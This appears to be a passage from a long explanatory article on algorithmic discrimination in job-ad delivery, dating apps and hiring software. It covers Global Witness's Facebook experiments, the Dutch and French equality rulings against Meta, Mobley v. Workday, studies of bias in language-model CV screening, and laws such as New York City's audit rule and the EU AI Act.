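Women would account for a third of the clicks if everybody saw the ad. But the system fills its 1,000 places from the 1,200 users most likely to click, and only a sixth of those are women. About 43 of the 50 interested women never see the ad, compared with 67 of the 100 interested men. If the system had no data on users except their sex, it would estimate a 2% chance of clicking for every man and a 1% chance for every woman, and all 1,000 places would go to men.

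The system also gathers little new evidence about the women it doesn't show the advertisement to, just as the hypothetical bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. The garage wants a good mechanic, and clicks are a poor measure of who would be one.

This can happen even if no programmer believes that women make bad mechanics. The pattern comes from users' clicks, because the system's makers chose to have it learn from clicks and deliver ads accordingly. Prices can also have an effect, because Facebook sells advertising space by auction. If clothes shops bid more to reach women, a garage with a small budget will reach mostly men, even if women are just as likely to click on its ad.

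### Global Witness's experiment

Global Witness, a campaign organisation based in Britain, tested the system by buying ads. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in an interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the ads used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) states that the French and Dutch tests specified only that the audience should be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. The ads' objective was set to clicks. Global Witness began testing in the United Kingdom in 2021 and later ran ads in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa.

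| Test | Job | Larger group among those who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| Six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

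The British figures come from Global Witness. Ekklesia, a British news site, published most of the later figures. The ratio of men to women on Facebook cannot explain the figures. If the mechanic ad had reached mostly men because most Dutch users were men, the receptionist ad would have too.

The pattern varied by region. In India, women made up 39% of those who saw an ad for a psychologist, while in Europe and South Africa they were the majority, according to a CNN report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This difference is more consistent with a system that learns from local users' clicks than with a programmer's rule that psychology is for women, although one ad is weak evidence.

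Global Witness worries that Facebook is making society's biases worse, as well as copying them. The experiment can't show whether Facebook makes them worse, because it did not measure how many men and women were qualified for each job or would have clicked on its ad. Most Dutch mechanics are men, and Meta could argue that an ad shown mostly to men was reaching likely applicants.

### Audits that allowed for qualifications and budget

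To address that argument, researchers at the University of Southern California bought pairs of ads for jobs that required the same qualifications, at one employer with more men on its staff and another with more women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. Qualifications do not explain the difference, since they were the same for both jobs. The researchers found no such skew when they ran similar ads on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without it.

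Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, had also worked on an earlier experiment at Northeastern University, published in 2019. That team ran identical ads with different budgets, and the campaigns with the smallest budgets reached a higher proportion of men, as expected from the way the ad auction works. The team also used pictures that were too transparent for people to see but that a computer could still detect. Facebook still delivered these ads unequally, so its software must have been sorting them by content rather than by users' reactions to the pictures. The experiment also found differences by race, which AlgorithmWatch's researchers were unable to check in Europe, according to the organisation's *Automated discrimination*.

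### Why Meta had to prove its case

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in June 2023. Under Article 10 of the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, a complainant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment* describes how this rule works for a rejected job applicant. The rule exists because the accused party usually holds the evidence, as the bank did in the loan example. Global Witness did not need access to Facebook's code, because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw their ads.

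In Opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025, the Institute held that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. It treated the display of job ads as a service, so Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had to comply with Dutch equality law. Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

On the substance, Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the inputs but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm was stereotyping people and to neutralise the effect, and had not shown that it had done so. Global Witness had also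 found that Facebook showed the ads to some age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

A presumption of this kind can be rebutted with evidence. In October 2023 the Institute ruled on a complaint from a dark-skinned student that Proctorio, a program for supervising online exams, had failed to recognise her face properly. According to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, her university proved that the software had disadvantaged her no more than it had light-skinned students. The Institute still criticised how the university had handled her complaint. Meta was also well placed to produce evidence, because it could have run Collier's test from St George's on its users' profiles, which nobody outside the company can do.

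That test would also help show whether "indirect" was the right word. If changing only a user's sex changed the estimated chance of a click, that would look more like direct discrimination. The French decision, as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, says the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and then calls this indirect discrimination. The label matters because a company has far more room to justify indirect discrimination than direct discrimination.

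### The French decision and Meta's reply

The Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, issued its decision on 10 October 2025, after complaints by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It recommended that Meta's Irish company and Facebook France ensure that job ads do not discriminate, and gave Meta three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. A Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." The Dutch Institute had found eight months earlier that a social media platform's algorithm discriminated by gender, though the campaigners thought the French decision was the first such finding by a European regulator.

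Neither decision is binding. The Dutch Institute's decisions are advisory, although HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* says the body "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm, and Dotto says Facebook "must revise" it. The complainants would have to go to court to force a change. In October 2026, nine months after the French deadline, Anadolu Ajansı discussed both decisions with Bannor and reported no change to the algorithm in response to either.

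Meta's main public defence has been that it does not let advertisers target these ads by gender. This is a good answer to ProPublica's 2016 findings but not to those of Global Witness, which never asked Facebook to target anyone by gender.

### The American settlement on housing ads

Meta had already agreed to correct its delivery system in the United States. The Justice Department sued the company over housing ads on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and to stop offering a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a system to reduce unequal delivery, under court oversight until June 2026.

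Once enough people have seen an ad, the new system compares them with the whole audience that the advertiser chose. If the proportions of men and women or of estimated racial groups differ, it adjusts the rest of the delivery to narrow the gap. In January 2023 the parties agreed that, by the end of that year, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing ads covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. If half of the chosen audience are women, a gap of 10% means that women make up at least 40% of those who see the ad. Global Witness's Dutch mechanic ad, with 96% men, would have fallen far short of that.

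Global Witness pointed out that the settlement covers only housing ads and American users. Meta later changed how it delivers job ads in the United States too, and Global Witness objects that it has not done the same worldwide, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. Because the system exists, it is hard for Meta to claim that correction is impossible. In a separate American complaint, Real Women in Trucking, represented by the law firm Gupta Wessler and the non-profit Upturn, used Meta's own data to accuse the company of steering job ads by age and gender.

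### Breeze, the dating app that reported itself

A system that counts men and women and then changes who sees an ad is using sex to make decisions. In 2023, the Dutch Institute considered a similar question, whether a system may lawfully make such adjustments based on skin colour. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly active users, suspected that its algorithm was discriminating and asked the Institute what it was allowed to do.

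Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so its algorithm matters more than that of an app where people can keep scrolling. The algorithm uses profile texts and past likes but has no access to photographs, and Breeze does not ask about ethnicity. After some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, Breeze examined its app and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often.

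This could happen even if every group were equally inclined to prefer its own. Suppose 900 users have light skin and 100 have dark skin, and everybody likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of the others. These figures are invented and ignore who is looking for men and who for women. The average light-skinned user's profile gets a like from 29% of viewers and the average dark-skinned user's from 21%, because most viewers have light skin. An algorithm that puts the most popular profiles first will turn that difference into a much larger one, as in the garage example.

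The Institute said that people are free to have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but that a company may not discriminate when it offers a service. It reasoned that dark-skinned users have less access to a service if it works much worse for them. It ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, but found indirect discrimination, for which Breeze had offered no justification. It concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm.

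De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the Institute accepted Breeze's own assumptions without any statistical analysis. They also think Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm, since matching people is plausibly a legitimate aim and there may be no better method. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the app harmed anyone, and is more useful on the question of remedies.

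### Whether correcting by group is discrimination

The case against such a correction is that it treats people differently because of their skin colour. Breeze has few places each day, so showing one user more often means showing another less often. Dutch law allows positive discrimination, which favours women or an ethnic minority to reduce existing inequality, but only if it is reasonably proportionate to that aim. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Institute found this incompatible with the law, and approved the scheme only after the university had restricted it to disciplines where women held fewer than 35% of the posts.

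The EU's Court of Justice accepts a quota only if it acts as a tiebreaker, allows exceptions, and is proportionate to the harm it is meant to prevent. Hilde Weerts and colleagues, whose work de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss, expect that courts applying current case law would probably treat corrections to algorithms as quotas. An automatic boost to one group's scores would have trouble meeting the Court's conditions.

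The Institute disagreed, arguing that a measure that prevents a discriminatory effect is not positive discrimination, because it makes dark-skinned users' position more equal without privileging them. Weerts and colleagues agree that repairing a biased system should not count as positive action. On this argument, light-skinned users have no right to the extra ads that a faulty algorithm showed them.

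The argument is convincing if one knows what an unbiased result would be. Suppose dark-skinned users in the invented app get 2% of all showings. They would get about 7.4% if showings were in proportion to likes, so raising their share to that level would only remove the algorithm's exaggeration. Raising it to 10%, their share of the users, would also offset other users' preferences, and the Institute considers that lawful. At 15%, they would be shown more than their share of the users, and Breeze would surely have to meet the conditions for positive discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that current law has no rules on how to measure discrimination in digital systems, so a company has to decide for itself how far to correct. It should also keep measuring, since a correction can overshoot, as Amsterdam's may have done.

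Correcting the delivery of job ads also has a drawback that supporters should admit. In the garage example, the original delivery would produce about 40 clicks, 33 from men and 7 from women. If the system had to show the ad to 500 men and 500 women, still choosing those most likely to click within each group, it would get about 20 clicks from men and 11 from women. The garage would lose about nine clicks, and more interested men would stop seeing the ad than interested women would start seeing it. However, many of the women who would not click today have seldom seen such ads. People who object to the lost clicks also assume that every click is equally valuable to the garage, which nobody has checked.

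Some changes avoid sorting people by group. Breeze could show every profile a minimum number of times, whatever the user's skin colour, although it would still need some data on ethnicity to check whether this worked. Facebook could deliver job ads to as many people in the chosen audience as the budget allows, without predicting who will click, but a garage with a small budget might still reach mostly men because of the ad auction.

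## Hiring software and the case against Workday

Facebook's system affects who hears about a vacancy, and hiring software then helps decide whose application a recruiter reads. Meta built and ran its system, so the complainants knew whom to accuse. One company usually makes hiring software and another uses it on applicants, so each can blame the other when an applicant complains. An issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, is whether applicants can hold the maker responsible. The case has not reached trial, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

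### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He says one job had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no human had read the application.

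How much a record like this proves depends on how often similar applicants succeed. If a qualified person normally gets past the first screening 5% of the time, about one such person in 170 would fail 100 times in a row by chance. If the normal rate is 1%, more than one in three would. Workday has told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in less than five years, so there must be many people with long runs of rejections.

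The plaintiffs now challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests earlier applicants for new openings. Workday got Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

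A tool like this can disadvantage older people without using anyone's age. Suppose a posting for a payroll clerk names ten skills, most of them software packages. A 28-year-old lists eight of the packages. A 55-year-old who has used the same eight writes "ran the payroll for 400 staff for 20 years", and the program recognises three skills. If older applicants more often write their CVs that way, they will get lower grades for the same ability. (This example is invented, and nobody has shown that Workday's tool works like this.)

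### Software as the employer's agent

Mobley sued in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts, but let him amend it. Workday argued that American employment discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither.

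In July 2024 Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be responsible, because the program only carried out the employer's own rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

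Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. On Workday's reading of the law, the vendor could not be liable either, even though it would be the only party that intended to discriminate.

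However, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under the case law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. That left disparate impact, so the lawsuit doesn't depend on what Workday's programmers believe about Black, older or disabled people.

Employers remain liable too. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, considers employers responsible for checking the tools they buy. The agency filed a brief supporting Mobley, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), it had not brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. Mobley had a practical reason to sue Workday, because each employer had rejected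 him only once or a few times and they all used Workday.

### The age claim grows to 15,000 people

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards, were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI, and were not recommended as a result. At this preliminary stage Mobley had only to make plausible allegations, and the only effect was that possible members of the collective would receive a notice.

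Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She also rejected the argument that each member must have been qualified for the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen to an applicant who isn't the best candidate. To win money, though, members may have to show more about their own qualifications.

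The federal age claim depends on whether the age discrimination statute lets job applicants sue over disparate impact. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have held that it lets only employees do so. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case. If the appeals court for her region eventually sides with Workday, the claim will fail even if the tools do put older people at a disadvantage.

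### California law

Three more plaintiffs had joined by 2026 and added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin's order of 6 March on part of the new complaint was widely covered, but the lawyer Heather Bussing summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The order of 22 June mattered more. Workday had argued that California's law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Lin held that it could, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools at its California headquarters and that the rejections originate there.

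Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also held that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct. Workday had wanted its liability to depend on that of its customers, which would have forced the plaintiffs to prove a case against the employers first. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 decision in which Justice Jenkins wrote for the California Supreme Court that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it carries out regulated activities for an employer.

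The June order also allowed a disability claim based on proxies to proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools in its own hiring. She dismissed them because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them, and she did not decide whether they were true.

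### Who holds the evidence

Workday told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the claims are false. It said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that the technology looks only at job qualifications. The company also said it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

Hiring software that uses only qualifications can still have a disparate impact. The American health-care score did not use race, yet it passed over Black patients. The results of Workday's bias tests would be much better evidence, but the plaintiffs cannot see them. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise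 other companies to arrange their testing the same way. A company that follows this advice can tell the public that it tests for bias without disclosing the results.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to get those data from customers on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Rejected job applicants have no data comparable to the audience figures that Facebook gave Global Witness.

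On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject the plaintiffs' request for a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

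These objections are serious, since a feature that an employer never switched on cannot have harmed its applicants, and the plaintiffs have to prove both a disparity and its cause. But the missing ages do not show whether the tools are fair. In 2025 Lin suggested identifying older applicants by their graduation years, a common proxy for age that would then help detect discrimination.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. That would be true even if the features did a lot of damage. Suppose older applicants got interviews for 5 in 100 applications without the features and 3 in 100 with them. Nearly every application would fail either way, but the features would have reduced these applicants' interviews by 40%. Comparing interview rates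 for similar people and jobs at the two sets of employers would be far more informative.

Having recruiters make the final choice does not necessarily remove an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice favoured one racial group, participants favoured the same group, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Human review at a real employer may work better or worse, but the employer would have to measure it to know.

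Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, members will have to bring their own lawsuits, and few people can afford to do that over one rejected application. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", though they denied causing unreasonable delays, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

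Applicants are also suing Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, on different legal grounds. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, which relies on consumer-reporting law and alleges that the company scored applicants without telling them enough about the scoring. The plaintiffs would therefore not need to prove discrimination.

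### The same mistake at every employer

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, all five will reject about 3 people (10,000 × 0.2⁵). If all five use one model that gives a person the same score each time, they will all reject the same 2,000 people. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference from its own records.

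In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems erred independently. In the example, the result is 625. Their experiments found that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same individuals, even if the models are separate. The effect on individuals was generally larger than the effect on groups, so someone can be rejected across a whole industry without belonging to a legally protected group.

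How far this applies to Workday is unclear. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a specific job posting, so the same person can be a "strong" match for one job and a "low" match for another. Mobley also alleged that some of the software learns each employer's preferences. The more it does this, the less likely it is to reject the same person everywhere, and the more it resembles the spreadsheet in Lin's example. Mobley's lawyers therefore need to show that some part of the system works against older applicants at most employers. Lin accepted that as plausible in 2024, partly because so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley.

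### Amazon's abandoned recruiting model

Mobley's complaint cited an earlier model that Amazon had built for its own use. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. A team began work in 2014 on software that would give applicants one to five stars, and trained it on ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

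Most accounts explain the penalty on the word "women's" only by the fact that men had sent most of the CVs, which would not be enough to cause it. If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, the word would not help to predict who got a job. The penalty would make sense if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, which would be bias in the data. It would also make sense if the developers had rewarded CVs for resembling those of past employees, 90% of whom would be men in this example, which would be a design choice. Dastin's report does not establish which of these happened.

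Amazon edited the software to ignore those terms, but could not rule out that it would sort people in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Amazon could examine its own model and hiring records together, which neither Workday's customers nor the people suing Workday can easily do.

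### Changing the name on a CV

Many employers now use language models to read CVs. Researchers test these models much as Collier tested the program at St George's, by changing only the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn each text into a list of numbers and rank CVs by how close their numbers are to the job description's. They gave more than 500 real CVs names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and matched them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the comparisons by race. Men's names did significantly better in 52% of the comparisons by sex, and women's in 11%. Black men's names never did significantly better than white men's. These percentages count comparisons with a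 statistically significant difference, however small, so they don't measure how many interviews a Black applicant would lose.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot-style models, including GPT-4o, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied names and backgrounds. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men scored lower. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

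*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. Each pair had one CV with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the test was repeated with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. The effect of order was therefore larger than the effect of gender, though no equality law forbids it. When the models rated one CV at a time, the difference between men and women was negligible.

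Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate. Any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as for several models with downloadable weights.

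### Why the results point in different directions

The type of model probably explains much of the disagreement. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested only measure how similar two texts are, so associations between names and jobs in their training text can directly affect the ranking. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers discourage prejudiced answers. That training may overcorrect, as it did with Google's image generator, but this is a guess because none of these experiments compared the same model before and after post-training. An and colleagues' finding on Black men also shows that chatbots do not always favour minorities.

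The effect of a bias also depends on the task. When a model must pick one of two equal candidates, even a slight leaning can decide the choice, whereas a model that rates candidates separately can give both the same mark. Small differences in scores also decide more cases when selection is strict, such as when only the top 10% get through.

An employer faces the same legal risk if its software favours women or Black applicants, because American employment law also protects men and white people. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that they do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. Opposite biases at two companies don't cancel out for applicants, because a man whom one company wrongly rejects may never apply to the other.

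Hiding candidates' names would not be enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's demographic group from a college and become biased as a result. Mobley likewise alleges that his Morehouse degree and graduation date revealed his race and age. In Karvonen and Marks's study, the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so an employer that checks a model by reading its explanations would miss it.

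Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model internally. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. They compared the lists for texts associated with different groups and found the direction in which race or sex shifted the numbers. If men's CVs averaged 8 in that direction and women's 2, the edit would set every CV to 5 and leave the other information alone. The edit reduced the gaps to under one percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

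An employer that rents a closed model over the internet can change the instructions but cannot make this edit, because only the maker has access to the model's internal numbers. This is a good practical reason to hold makers responsible, though only the employer can test the complete setup, with its own job descriptions and threshold.

The models in these four experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. A few lines of context were enough to produce a bias in the same model, so an employer cannot use the old figures to predict even the direction of bias in a new one. It would have to repeat the name test on the version it uses and after each update.

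### New York City's audit rule

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require a minimum ratio.

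Few employers appear to have complied. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs does. An employer can avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters make the final decision, which is similar to Workday's argument in court.

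In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Mills reports that the city had misdirected complaints and checked the published audits only superficially. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation for each day of unlawful use. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

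Better enforcement would not fix the measure itself. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. Each group's overall selection rate is 30%, so the ratio between them is a perfect 1, even though race seems to matter a great deal in both kinds of job. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an audit on its overall figures and still systematically screen people out.

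The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejected every applicant over 40 could still get perfect audit results, so the published reports would not help the 15,000 people in the age claim against Workday. But the rule forces employers to publish some results, whereas Workday could keep its own tests confidential, partly because it had never submitted the data to a regulator.

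## Laws that place duties on makers and users

New York City's law makes employers publish an audit of software that is already screening applicants. Other laws and proposals aim for earlier bias checks. They differ in whether the duty falls on the maker or the user, when it begins, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

### The Toronto Declaration

*Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* (Amnesty International and Access Now, 2018) was an early attempt to spell out such duties. It applied existing human rights law to systems that learn from data. The text is better known as the Toronto Declaration, after the city where the two campaign organisations launched it.

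Under the Declaration, states must investigate a system for discrimination before they buy or build it, where possible, and keep testing it in use. They should disclose where public bodies use machine learning, and keep systems that nobody can examine out of high-risk areas. The tests should cover a system's "markers of success", including its target, and look for feedback loops, such as when checking a group makes it look guilty. Companies should consult the people affected, correct the bias they find, publish the risks and submit risky systems to outside auditors. If they cannot reduce a serious risk enough, they should not use the system. People who suffer discrimination should be told how to challenge it and receive a remedy, which may include compensation.

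Some of these demands go further than the laws that followed. For example, the Declaration says affected groups should have "decision-making power" in design and testing. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, and the city started its pilot a year after the council told it to stop. The Declaration also suggests that companies publish samples of their training data where there is a risk of discrimination. That would help outsiders find biased labels, but a sample of Rotterdam's data would have contained private details about people on welfare.

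The Toronto Declaration warns that the people behind the technology "bring their own biases" and recommends more diverse teams. The experiment with 400 engineers gives little support to diversifying teams, but it strongly supports the warning about unrepresentative data.

The Declaration is not itself binding, because campaigners rather than states wrote it. The word "must" in it has legal force only where the text repeats a treaty, as when it quotes the UN Human Rights Committee on Article 26. A company that ignores the rest risks only bad publicity.

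### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation, covers companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there. Its heaviest duties apply to uses listed as "high-risk", including university admissions, recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and many uses of facial recognition. The recruitment entry expressly includes targeted job advertisements, but Meta could still argue that Facebook's delivery system is a general advertising tool that some customers happen to use for vacancies.

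Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers to train high-risk systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Makers must also examine the data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. Rotterdam's welfare data would probably not have been representative enough, because they included far too few young people.

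The data behind the American health-care score would have been much harder to fault, because the insurers' bills were accurate. Another part of Article 10 is more useful in such a case, because it requires makers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The score's maker would have had to state that it used cost as a measure of the need for care. A doctor might well have objected to that assumption, but the Act does not require the maker to show it to one. Makers of most systems on the list also check their own compliance, and an authority may ask to see the documents later.

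The Act might not have covered the program at St George's. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Franglen set the program's weights by hand. A university that trained a model on the same files today could not rely on that exclusion.

The EU restricts the use of ethnic data, which makes it harder to check for racial bias. Article 10 also relaxes these restrictions by letting the maker of a high-risk system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The maker must first establish that other data, such as anonymous or artificial records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the ethnic data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

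This permission removes a legal obstacle but supplies no data. If the invented bank never asked applicants about their ethnicity, its software supplier would still have nothing to compare. The 2024 text also gave the permission only to makers, although the user usually holds the records of the people the system has scored. Sex, age and nationality are not specially protected data, so Amsterdam could compare error rates by nationality without the permission.

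A maker that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

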